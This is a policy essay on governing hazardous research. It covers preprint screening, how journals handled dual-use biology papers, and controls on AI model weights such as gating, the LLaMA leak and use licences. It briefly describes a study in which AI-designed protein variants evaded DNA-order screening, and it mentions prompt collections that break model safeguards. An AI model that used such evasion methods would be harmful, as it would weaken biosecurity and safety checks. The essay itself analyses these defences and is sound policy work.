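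Smith and Sandbrink propose that preprint servers could agree not to post a paper that another server has flagged as potentially concerning until it has been through appropriate peer review. They argue that this is feasible because there are few prominent preprint servers compared with journals. They would also require authors to declare that their research has no dual-use potential, and have servers reject papers without the declaration. Authors could avoid these checks by choosing a server that doesn't screen, so Smith and Sandbrink expect that funders, institutions and possibly journals would have to steer them towards servers that do.

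Preprint servers already have some of what they would need to coordinate screening. Sever describes years of conversations with arXiv's staff about aligning policies. medRxiv won't post a manuscript that is already on another server, and both it and bioRxiv use software to find text that has appeared elsewhere. arXiv already makes some computer scientists wait for peer review, though it does this to control quality. Confidentiality is an obstacle because arXiv's moderators treat submissions as privileged, as a journal's referees would, so authors would probably have to agree, when they upload a paper, to let servers share flags about it.

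Holding a paper until peer review also assumes that the reviewers will look for hazards. Sharma and colleagues' method flagged a preprint on how a bat coronavirus might spill over into people. A shared flag would have delayed the study, but its publication in the journal *PLoS Pathogens* in April 2026 doesn't show whether the reviewers considered the risk or only the science. Some journals ask reviewers to look for dual-use risks, but a server would need to know which journals do.

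Determined authors could still put a refused paper on a personal website. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a 2022 forum proposal, gives the example of an angry author who posts a refused paper on Twitter, where it goes viral. This is a real risk with authors who know their work is hazardous and want attention. But the proposal also points out that people can publish hazardous work by accident, and a flag might be the first warning they get. They would have little reason to evade it, so shared flags may work best for their papers.

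Delay is a more serious problem. Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science* reports that preprint servers hosted more than 30,000 of the 125,000 scientific articles on COVID-19 published between January and October 2020. One preprint showed that people were most infectious up to three days before their symptoms began, a finding that changed quarantine policy in many countries. It appeared in a journal a month later. A hold might affect only a few papers a week in normal times, but in an outbreak many more papers would be about a dangerous pathogen, so more would be flagged when speed mattered most. medRxiv had historically declined work on pathogens of pandemic potential, but made an exception for the new coronavirus so that knowledge about its variants could spread quickly. A shared system would need a similar exception and someone with the authority to grant it.

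Flagging risky research can also draw attention to it. One commenter on the forum proposal warned that specific public criteria could point unsophisticated attackers to the topics that experts fear most, and that refused papers might collect in one place. Sharma and colleagues released their annotated dataset so that others could check their work, but it may also help someone find the riskiest abstracts. Servers could keep their flags private, but authors would then find it hard to contest a mistaken one, particularly if several servers relied on it.

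A commenter in the forum debate also thought that identifying biological hazards accurately was probably hard, and that screening might tempt authors to disguise what their work could do. arXiv's moderators are specialists in their subjects, but that doesn't make them good judges of how a criminal would use a result. bioRxiv and medRxiv dealt with this by having a few outside experts on call. Such a group might be able to review five doubtful papers a week, but not a hundred AI papers, at least without paid staff.

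Servers can spare volunteers some of these judgements by excluding a whole category of papers. During the pandemic, bioRxiv and medRxiv received many computer-generated predictions that some existing drug or alternative medicine would treat COVID-19, and worried that people would rush to buy the products. They refused all predictions that had no laboratory evidence. Sever reports that scientists and clinicians generally applauded, since serious researchers would have done the experiments anyway. A similar rule for AI would need a category that moderators can recognise at a glance and that contains few papers the field needs quickly.

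## How journals have handled hazardous biology

Journals have screened papers for hazardous biology since 2003, ten years before bioRxiv opened. Unlike a preprint server, a journal can spend months on a doubtful paper, send it to specialists and ask the authors to change it. Even so, journals have almost never refused a paper because it was dangerous.

### The 2003 statement

After the September 2001 terrorist attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, US scientists and politicians asked whether journals were helping people make biological weapons. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes the papers that worried them. In 2001 Australian scientists working on a contraceptive for mice reported a modified mousepox virus that killed even immunised animals, which raised fears that someone could alter smallpox similarly. In 2002 another group described how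 it had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

On 10 January 2003, a day after a public workshop at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, a group of mostly journal editors met to agree on a response. The resulting text, the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), had 32 signatories, including the editors of *Nature* and *Science* and Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had made the poliovirus. They agreed that journals should have a process for reviewing papers that raise security issues, and that if an editor concludes that the potential harm outweighs the benefit, "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

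Nearly all of the group thought that some information was too dangerous to publish, but they admitted they couldn't yet define it. They also promised to publish enough detail for other scientists to reproduce an experiment, but an attacker would often want the same detail. Each editor had to resolve this conflict case by case. The Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2003) reported that the microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected to having editors make these decisions.

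The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which had pressed for the workshop, now screens submissions to all 16 of its journals. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe the procedure. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for names on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. People also answer a set of questions about how someone might misuse the research. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee. The committee includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which has advised the US government on dual-use research since 2004.

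Few journals did anything similar. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey of 400 randomly selected life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had reviewed such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Harris (2016), a security researcher at the University of Maryland, cites another survey, in which 11 of 127 editors said their journal had a written policy. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one, although nearly 75% of the editors agreed they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity.

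### What a low refusal rate can show

Rappert collected counts from two publishers, and Philip Campbell of *Nature* later gave a third count to the committee that produced the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

| Journals | Manuscripts | Flagged or given extra review | Refused on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, sample after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | none |
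| Nature Publishing Group, biology, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | none |
| *Nature*, 2015–2016 | not reported | 6 | none |

The Nature group flagged about one manuscript in 2,600, and the ASM journals gave extra review to about one in 5,300. Sharma and colleagues' automated screen would flag about one bioRxiv preprint in 100. The screenings covered different papers in different years, and the automated one flagged some papers for their subject alone. But even if nine in ten of its flags were wrong, it would still have found hazards more than twice as often as the Nature group's editors did, so the editors probably missed some.

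The absence of refusals is weaker evidence than it looks, because editors had so few papers to consider refusing. If each paper flagged at the Nature group had a 10% chance of being refused, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 28 was (0.9^28 ≈ 0.052). A refusal rate much above 10% is therefore unlikely, but 28 papers are too few to distinguish a rate of 3% from zero.

Refusal rates also leave out work that authors withheld. Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness* (2009) covers a survey of American life scientists, some of whom had dropped or withheld research over misuse concerns before it reached a journal. The National Academies sent the survey to 10,000 people and received 1,570 complete replies. People who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is poor evidence of how common such decisions were.

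Between 2009 and early 2014, the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged two grant applications for potential misuse but rejected both on scientific merit. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that journal editors almost always published risky virus papers in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety precautions and often with an editorial explaining the work's value.

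The survey of 127 editors found none who had refused a paper on security grounds alone, but Nightingale (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, recalls an editor telling a 2008 meeting that her journal had refused two. One concerned smallpox and diagnostic tests, and the other modelled anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper was published elsewhere after its author wouldn't change it to the editor's satisfaction. Harris knew of no other refusals by 2016, so at least one of the two known refusals did not prevent publication.

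US regulators have been much more willing than journals to refuse hazardous work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the office that oversees dangerous pathogens classed 91 proposals as restricted experiments from 2006 to 2013. It approved 31 with safety measures and refused 60, all of which would have added drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control. The law had already singled out these experiments as hazardous, so a high refusal rate is unsurprising. But the regulator could also stop the work before anyone had done it, while an editor receives a finished manuscript that its authors can send to another journal.

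### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Until then, scientists had known H5N1 to pass between mammals only by direct contact.

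The NSABB reviewed both manuscripts that November and advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the mutations or the experimental details needed to repeat the work. According to a table of the board's reviews that Harris reproduces, it had advised publishing three earlier manuscripts, two about the 1918 influenza virus and one about smallpox, with added explanation.

Under the board's plan, people with a legitimate need would receive the missing details, but nobody could say who would decide who qualified. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, so no authority was both able and willing to control distribution. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* adds that US policy since 1985 had treated basic research as either open or classified. Classifying the papers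 was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

While the argument continued, a group of 40 flu researchers paused such experiments. Participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 concluded that the journals should publish full versions once someone had worked out how to explain the research to the public. In March the NSABB examined revised manuscripts and largely reversed its advice. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and Fouchier's data and methods, but not as he had written them. It also urged the US government to create a way to give selected people access to sensitive scientific information.

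The revisions probably helped to change the board's mind, but Harris notes that the board and the WHO also feared that limiting access to the results would endanger a 2011 agreement. In that agreement, reached after years of debate, countries had agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic.

The Dutch government separately barred Fouchier from sending his paper to the American journal until he had an export licence. He got it, and both papers appeared in 2012. The licence requirement was the only step in the affair with legal force, and it delayed the paper without keeping any of it secret. The board could only advise, and the journals would have had to enforce its advice. Campbell later told the National Academies that *Nature*'s editors had decided in 2012, as a general policy, not to redact key findings or share them only with selected recipients.

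### The botulinum toxin sequence

In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. They agreed to remove the toxin's genetic sequence from two papers, which the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* then published.

Redaction was easier here than for H5N1. The authors had to remove only one item, the sequence, and were willing to do so. They could still describe the patient and the toxin, and the secrecy could end once doctors had a treatment.

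Maslanka and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the original fear was mistaken. Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution given what the original authors believed in 2013. But it also kept most outside experts from examining the evidence for that belief, and they might otherwise have found the resemblance to known toxins sooner.

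### The horsepox synthesis

David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Critics feared that publishing the method would help someone recreate smallpox. After other journals declined the paper, *PLOS ONE* consulted its committee on dual-use research, which judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The journal published the paper in January 2018 without removing the method.

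At least one of the earlier refusals was only partly about danger. Kai Kupferschmidt reported in the news section of *Science* that the journal's editors had told the team the paper offered too little new biology to justify the administrative burden of handling dual-use research. So a journal with no formal rule against hazardous papers may still turn some away because reviewing them is a nuisance. But the refusals only delayed publication and lost the team some prestige, and they didn't protect the public once another journal had accepted the paper.

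*What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* connects cases like this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which a controversial act becomes more likely when many people decide independently whether to do it. If each journal would independently refuse a paper with probability q, the chance that n journals all refuse it is q to the power of n. If q is 0.9, an invented figure for a paper that most editors dislike, the chance that all refuse is 0.59 for five journals and 0.12 for twenty, so an author willing to try twenty would probably get the paper published.

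Editors' decisions aren't fully independent, since many editors share the same worries and might consult the same experts. They usually don't know which journals have already refused a paper. Having many journals helps protect valuable papers from a few overcautious editors, but it also means that journals can't reliably block a paper unless they agree on a standard or share their decisions.

Every major dispute over whether to publish hazardous biology has ended in publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and work on H5N1 bird flu, H7N1 bird flu and horsepox, all of which editors and their advisers eventually decided to publish.

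### Managed access to AI-designed proteins

In October 2025 *Science* tried an arrangement much like the one nobody had been able to set up for H5N1, this time for a paper by Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* is about the software that DNA manufacturers use to compare customers' orders with known dangerous sequences.

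The team used AI protein-design tools to write altered versions of dangerous proteins. It then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through several screening programs, which missed many of them. The programs' makers worked with the team to improve them, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to remain dangerous. The team did all its tests on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

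If *Science* had published all the data, readers could have seen which sequences escaped detection. If the authors had simply deleted them, companies that make screening software couldn't have tested their own products on them. *Science* therefore accepted managed access, which means that only vetted applicants can obtain the hazardous material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, runs it as follows:

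1. The authors sort their data and code into tiers according to how hazardous they are. The main findings appear openly in the paper, and IBBIS holds the restricted files.
2. A researcher who wants restricted files applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their institution and what they intend to do with them.
3. Biosecurity experts review the request to check that the applicant is a genuine researcher with a relevant purpose.
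4. An approved applicant signs an agreement on how they will use the files, including a promise not to disclose them, and then receives the files.
5. Restrictions can end when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS has to stop.

Campbell had told the National Academies that this kind of scheme was infeasible in practice. He asked who would hold the data, which criteria would determine access, who would decide, and how a university could keep the information confidential. Managed access through IBBIS offers workable answers to the first three questions. It still depends on trust for confidentiality, because a signed agreement lets IBBIS hold a recipient responsible for a leak but can't recall the leaked file. The scheme therefore works better when fewer people need the data.

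It also depends on authors who want to be careful. The Microsoft team was studying how to improve a defence and had good reasons to keep its data from attackers. The case shows that a leading journal will accept restricted data from such authors. It is much weaker evidence that a journal could impose the same terms on a team that wanted everything public, since that team could submit its paper elsewhere, as the horsepox team did.

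Export law could complicate the arrangement. The National Academies report explains that unclassified research is mostly exempt from US export controls as long as it is published openly. Authors who agree to restrict their results may lose the exemption and need a licence to share them with foreign colleagues. Harris considers this useful because a licensing office would decide in an orderly way who should see the material, but many scientists would probably see it as a reason to publish everything.

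### Tiers for pathogen data

AI models trained on biological data raise a related problem, because a model may learn from a database what no single paper explains. Some developers already leave hazardous data out of training. The Arc Institute, for example, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025. But anyone can download Evo 2's weights and train it further on public virus data, so the exclusion offers only partial protection.

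*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a 2026 policy article in *Science*, proposes graded access to biological data, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model what makes a pathogen more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues recommend something similar for papers, with open summaries and controlled access to high-risk methods.

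US advisers have rejected such restrictions before. Falkow, who chaired a National Research Council committee on pathogen genome data, explained in The Scientist's *NRC wants genome data unfettered* why it advised leaving the data unrestricted. He thought science had more to gain from free exchange and shouldn't organise itself around "worry about a small number of people". AI weakens this argument somewhat, because a model may help people who couldn't have interpreted the raw data themselves. But vaccine designers need much of the same data. Copies of existing genomes are also already all over the world, so it is sensible to limit the controls to new data.

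In September 2025 the WHO met with major publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to discuss dual-use research. According to the WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, the participants wanted stronger management of sensitive data and code, more expertise in new fields and more consistent ways of assessing risk. They also saw alternative publication routes as a weakness.

### The case against withholding

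Campbell objects to redaction mainly because it prevents other scientists from checking and extending a result, as the botulinum case illustrates. He also worries that delays and uncertainty about credit could discourage young scientists from entering a field, leaving fewer people to work on defences.

Withholding can also slow defence more directly. The NSABB itself listed surveillance among the potential benefits of the H5N1 research. A veterinary laboratory that knows which mutations matter can look for them in infected birds, but a laboratory in a poor country may not be on any list of approved recipients. Vetting can fix this only if the people who run it think to include such laboratories, or if the laboratories learn that the information exists and apply for it.

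Withholding a paper often does little to keep its findings secret. The National Academies note that scientists also share results through conferences, patents and informal conversation, and that hackers can steal digital files. Researchers may have been discussing their work for a year before they submit it to a journal. Fouchier had presented his H5N1 findings at a scientific meeting before the board gave its advice, so some people already knew the outline.

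*COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* argues that biosecurity reviews are not an effective way to stop people misusing published virus sequences. It argues instead for making data traceable and publishing reviewers' comments on dual-use risks. Managed access provides some traceability, because the organisation that holds the files knows who received them.

These objections are strongest when a journal removes the finding itself, and weaker when it publishes the finding but restricts a data file that qualified people can still get. Even imperfect secrecy can be useful for a while. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who co-wrote a paper for the National Academies committee, suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information. Even a few months' delay would help if someone is using the time to prepare a defence. The case for withholding is much weaker without a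 planned defence or an end date.

### What transfers to AI papers

Screening in biology started from lists. US policy in the 2010s covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective. The lists made screening easy, because a program can search for the name of a virus and an editor can compare a paper with seven categories. But speakers at the National Academies' meetings called the lists both too broad and too narrow. They cited a 2005 paper that modelled how botulinum toxin could spread through the milk supply. The usual biosafety checks would probably have missed it because it involved no laboratory work.

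Most hazardous AI papers resemble the milk paper more than the flu papers, because their authors work with code and data and have little reason to know about biosafety rules. A list for AI would have to name capabilities, such as a method for removing a model's safeguards, rather than organisms. Deciding whether a method fits such a category takes more judgement than finding the name of a virus, and the list would keep going out of date as new capabilities appeared. Sharma and colleagues point out that even in biology, current lists of agents don't cover novel proteins that AI designs.

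Biology journals could also rely on checks that other institutions had already made. The Online Ethics Center describes a proposal to have biosafety committees approve seven types of risky study, and about 400 US institutions already had such committees for genetic research. In its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer asks researchers to name the authority that approved a regulated study and give the reference number. An editor can check that in minutes. Most AI researchers would have no such number, because few of their institutions review the dangers of a model or method. A conference could ask for one, but universities would need time to set up the committees.

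Early review could save editors from some of their hardest decisions. According to Laboratory Equipment, Smith and Sandbrink suggest that journals review a study's methods before the work begins and promise to publish the result. A biosecurity expert could join the review if the plan looked risky. This approach suits slow, well-defined experiments better than most AI research, in which teams often change their methods every few weeks.

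Expertise is scarce in both biology and AI. Imperiale told the National Academies that neither editors nor reviewers had the training to recognise dual-use research of concern. Journal editors also had no established way to seek advice from US government experts, according to the National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented*. But biology had a small community of people who had worked on these questions for years, and ASM could put some of them on a committee. AI venues have less to build on. Hurst and Bobier found that roughly half of leading life-science journals had policies on dual-use research, compared with 22% of AI journals.

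International agreement would be difficult too. Fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern, according to Sharma and colleagues. Piers Millett, a biosecurity consultant, told the National Academies that many developing countries suspect the United States of raising the issue to protect its technological lead. AI conferences would face the same suspicion if they restricted models, and the NeurIPS sanctions dispute showed how quickly such suspicion can lead to a boycott.

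Biology and AI differ most in how soon someone can use what a venue releases. A reader of a virology paper still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, which leaves some time to prepare a defence after publication. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model within minutes of downloading its weights. A mistaken decision to publish could therefore do harm much sooner in AI than in biology.

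Authors can, however, withhold weights and still report their results, as with the botulinum sequence. Managed access should therefore suit weights and collections of prompts that reliably break a model's safeguards. It suits methods less well, because a hazardous technique may fit into one paragraph and be the paper's whole contribution. A conference that wanted to copy the *Science* arrangement would first need an organisation willing to hold the files and vet applicants for as long as the files remain dangerous.

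## Restricting who can download model weights

Hugging Face's gating feature already provides part of what a conference would need to copy the *Science* arrangement. In that arrangement, IBBIS vets each applicant for the hazardous protein data, whereas on Hugging Face the developer normally decides whether to restrict access, what to ask applicants and whom to approve.

### How a gate works

According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a model is not gated until its author turns gating on in the settings. Users then have to log in and agree to share their username and email address with the author. Authors can add questions about employer, country or intended use, and checkboxes for commitments such as not using the model commercially. They can also block users in the European Union, whom Hugging Face locates by IP address.

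Approval is automatic unless the author changes the setting, so anyone who submits the form gets the files immediately. Under manual approval, the author accepts or rejects each person, and a rejected user can't apply again. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not organisations. Authors who want stricter checks can run them elsewhere. When Meta first released Llama 2, for instance, users had to apply on Meta's own website.

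Authors can download a list of everyone who applied for access, with names, email addresses and dates. They can also withdraw anyone's access at any time without notice. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes similar controls for groups of models. Withdrawing access prevents further downloads but doesn't affect files the user has already saved. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can no longer monitor its use, update its safeguards or shut it down. The user can also pass the files on without the developer knowing.

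Because gates are voluntary, they mostly cover models whose developers already care who gets them. Hugging Face could require gates for certain models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that hosting platforms are the natural place for know-your-customer measures, the identity checks that banks make, because developers don't control access after release. Hugging Face couldn't vet applicants for more than two million models, but it might be able to do so for a few dozen of the most capable.

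### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta promised to decide each request individually. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply.

On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the model on 4chan as a torrent, so people could download it from one another instead of from a central site. The date comes from Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta didn't deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta asked GitHub to take down one user's copy, and Hugging Face's chief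 executive warned people not to upload the weights.

In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, calling the leak predictable and asking how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria. Meta did not become more secretive with later models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an analysis of open-weight releases, records that Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model.

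### How many people a gate can hold

The senators' question about numbers matters because the risk of a leak grows with every person approved. Suppose each of n approved users independently re-uploads the weights with probability q. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)^n

Nobody has measured q, so the values here are invented.

| Approved users | No leak if q = 0.0001 | No leak if q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
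| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 37% | less than 0.01% |

A developer willing to accept a 5% chance of a leak could approve about 510 people if q is 0.0001, but only about 50 if it is 0.001. The formula also suggests that Meta's vetting needn't have been unusually careless. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, and each had a one in 1,400 chance of leaking the weights, a leak would have been about as likely as not.

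The formula assumes that users act independently, which is doubtful because the same event can tempt or anger all of them. Suppose 10,000 users are all in the same situation, which is equally likely to be calm or tense. Each user's chance of leaking the weights, q, is zero in the calm situation and 0.0002 in the tense one. The average is still 0.0001, but the chance of no leak rises from 37% to about 57% because the leaks are concentrated in the tense case. Leaks after the first add little harm, so for a given average risk, this kind of dependence makes a large group somewhat safer than the formula suggests.

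Other complications weaken a gate. Users don't all have the same q, and someone who applies intending to leak the model has a q close to 1. If a developer with 100 careful users admits one more person who has a 50% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak rises from 1% to just over 50%. That person adds more risk than thousands of careful users would, and automatic approval lets such people in. More people may also be able to reach the files than have approved accounts, since a researcher may save them on a server shared by the whole laboratory, or a hacker may steal them.

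A gate therefore suits a group of tens or perhaps a few hundred people whose identities the developer has checked and who would lose something by leaking, such as a job or access to the next model. It also works better for a limited time. Hugging Face lists early access to research models before a wider release as a common use of gating. A developer who automatically approves thousands of accounts can't expect a gate to keep the weights secret, but can still use the list of email addresses to warn users about a flaw.

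Leakers are also hard to punish, because everyone's copy is the same. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) suggests that hubs could alter the weights slightly for each download, so that an unauthorised copy would identify the account it came from. In the compliance model, this would raise p, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty. It would deter an academic with a reputation more than someone registered under a false name, and it couldn't bring back the leaked files.

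### How common gates and copies are

The best figures on gating show gated models' share of downloads, not their share of all models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Hugging Face employees, uses the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers hired annotators to label 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Gated models accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Models that only required users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4%, and those that also required users to share information accounted for 1.2%.

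That figure probably understates how often leading developers use gates. Nearly 30% of downloads in 2025 were for models that classify text and images or convert them into a searchable form, which few developers have reason to gate. Gates also discourage downloads, and people who turn to an ungated copy add to the ungated total. The share of downloads from models that only ask users to accept conditions fell from 3.3% in 2024 to 2.4% in 2025, although Longpre and colleagues describe gating as increasing.

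No comparable count exists for the leading models of late 2026, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one use of a gate. This open model from Switzerland has a gate on Hugging Face that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The model's Apache 2.0 licence lets recipients redistribute the files, so someone who gets them from another user may never see the policy.

Copies of popular models are common. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers. Of the 100 most popular language models in that sample, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. The audit covers gated and ungated models together, so it shows how easily copies appear but not how many bypass a gate.

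Longpre and colleagues name Meta's Llama series as an example of gating, yet a repackaged version of one small Llama model accounted for 1% of all downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user complains of a long wait for access to several Llama models. Another suggests looking for an ungated copy and names an account that uploads them. The thread is only an anecdote, but *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that access permission was the most frequent topic, with 85 instances.

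These copies may not break any rule. Some licences allow redistribution, and *It's Time to Act* notes that Hugging Face doesn't require copies or modified versions of a gated model to be gated too. It proposes that hubs require this and use software that compares models to find copies. Looking for identical files would miss almost all of them. Wang and Buyya compared 738 groups of files in which different publishers had compressed the same model with the same settings, and 724 groups (98.1%) contained no identical files.

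A looser comparison might work. In 23 pairs of files that differed because their publishers had calibrated the compression differently, the names and shapes of the internal components always matched, and in the typical pair 81% of the comparable bytes were the same. Software could probably recognise such a copy, although further training could make the relationship harder to detect.

Hugging Face might not want to enforce such a rule. Three organisations that repackage models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, and they help users by making large models run on cheaper hardware. Users could also go elsewhere. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, notes that these models also circulate through platforms such as ModelScope, and that a large organisation may download a model once and then run it from its own servers. A developer may therefore see one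 approved account and not know how many people use the model through it.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

Developers can also set conditions on what people do with a model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed doing this through licences, which already govern how people share software. Under a behavioural-use clause, users may run, change and share the model as long as they don't use it for certain purposes. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorted such clauses into 22 types and found that nearly all of them simply prohibit a use.

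The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that one of them, BigScience OpenRAIL-M, contains restrictions on harassment and defamation similar to those in Meta's Llama licence and Google's Gemma licence. Llama counts as open-weight rather than open source largely because of such conditions, since open-source licences let people use the software for any purpose.

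Behavioural-use licences spread quickly. Gorwa and Veale found OpenRAIL licences on 0.54% of Hugging Face's model repositories in September 2022. By 2025, according to *New Tools are Needed*, 12.1% of models had a RAIL licence and 61.5% had an open-source one. The two studies may define the licences differently, but the growth is too large for that to explain. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, probably accounts for much of the growth, because it uses such a licence and people have made thousands of variants of it.

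In Longpre and colleagues' sample, however, models with an acceptable-use policy in their licence fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025. Google has since released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no acceptable-use policy. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the licence as a benefit to developers, who no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. To enforce such a clause, a developer has to learn of the breach, identify the user and bring a case in a country whose courts will hear it. An anonymous fraudster therefore has almost no chance of being successfully sued, however much a lost lawsuit would cost. The clauses probably do restrain large companies, because their lawyers may read the licence before a product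 ships and they have assets and a reputation to protect. However, these companies are seldom the users developers worry about most.

### How restrictions get lost

A clause in a model's terms can influence only people who know about it. Many people use a model in a modified version or inside another program, and the original terms often don't reach them.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced how licences change when people on Hugging Face build new models from existing ones. They found 162 types of licence and ordered most of them so that 84% of the changes ran in the same direction. Licences generally moved from commercial ones, with terms set by a company, towards permissive ones, which allow almost anything, and copyleft ones, which require modified versions to stay equally open. They call the pattern somewhat surprising. Some commercial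 licences set conditions on sharing modified models. The older Gemma licence, for example, required anyone who passed one on to include a copy of the agreement.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tracked the use of models in finished software. They collected licence data on 1.6 million models and searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. To exclude projects that only named a model in a comment, they checked that the code ran it. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models. They then used a scanning tool to identify the licences in each project and a table of rules to determine whether those licences were compatible with the model's.

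Of 362,424 links between a model and a project with known licences, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the rules in the table. In 85% of these cases, the model had a licence written for machine learning, the category that includes behavioural-use licences, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of projects that used models with machine-learning licences kept such a licence. Projects kept copyleft terms, which software developers have known for decades, in 25.3% of cases.

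The 35.5% depends heavily on the table of rules used. The rate fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues used a European Union table designed for ordinary software, and to 1.1% with one from an earlier study. They argue that their table is more accurate because it covers machine-learning licences, which require developers to pass on the original terms. But a project can put its own code under a permissive licence and still tell users to follow the model's terms, and the scan could miss that notice if it is on the project's main page rather than in a licence file. The study is therefore better evidence that restrictions become hard to see than that a third of projects are breaking the law. It also doesn't measure misuse, since a harmless translation tool can have the wrong licence.

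Most of the conflicts would be easy to fix. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4% of the cases where a project's licence conflicted with a model's. Hugging Face could run a similar check when someone uploads a modified model and names the original, and refuse any licence that drops the earlier restrictions. Choosing another licence would take the uploader a few minutes. The check would keep the terms visible, but it would not stop users from knowingly ignoring them.

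### Risk documentation in model cards

A model card should tell users about risks whether or not the licence restricts anything. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found large differences in how developers fill in the sections on intended use, evaluation and limitations. It also cites a study that found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

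Wu and colleagues studied 66,909 models and found that popular ones had longer model cards, with more code examples and links. None of the 31 features they measured concerns risks, so the study can't show whether the cards covered them. The sample also leaves out most of the site. They began with 2.67 million models and excluded, among others, about 900,000 with fewer than two likes, so the typical card is probably worse than those in the study.

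Documentation also deteriorates as people build on one another's models. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards got shorter from one generation to the next, while phrases such as "automatically generated" became much more common. This is a problem because modifying a model may change its risks, and the original card can't cover the change.

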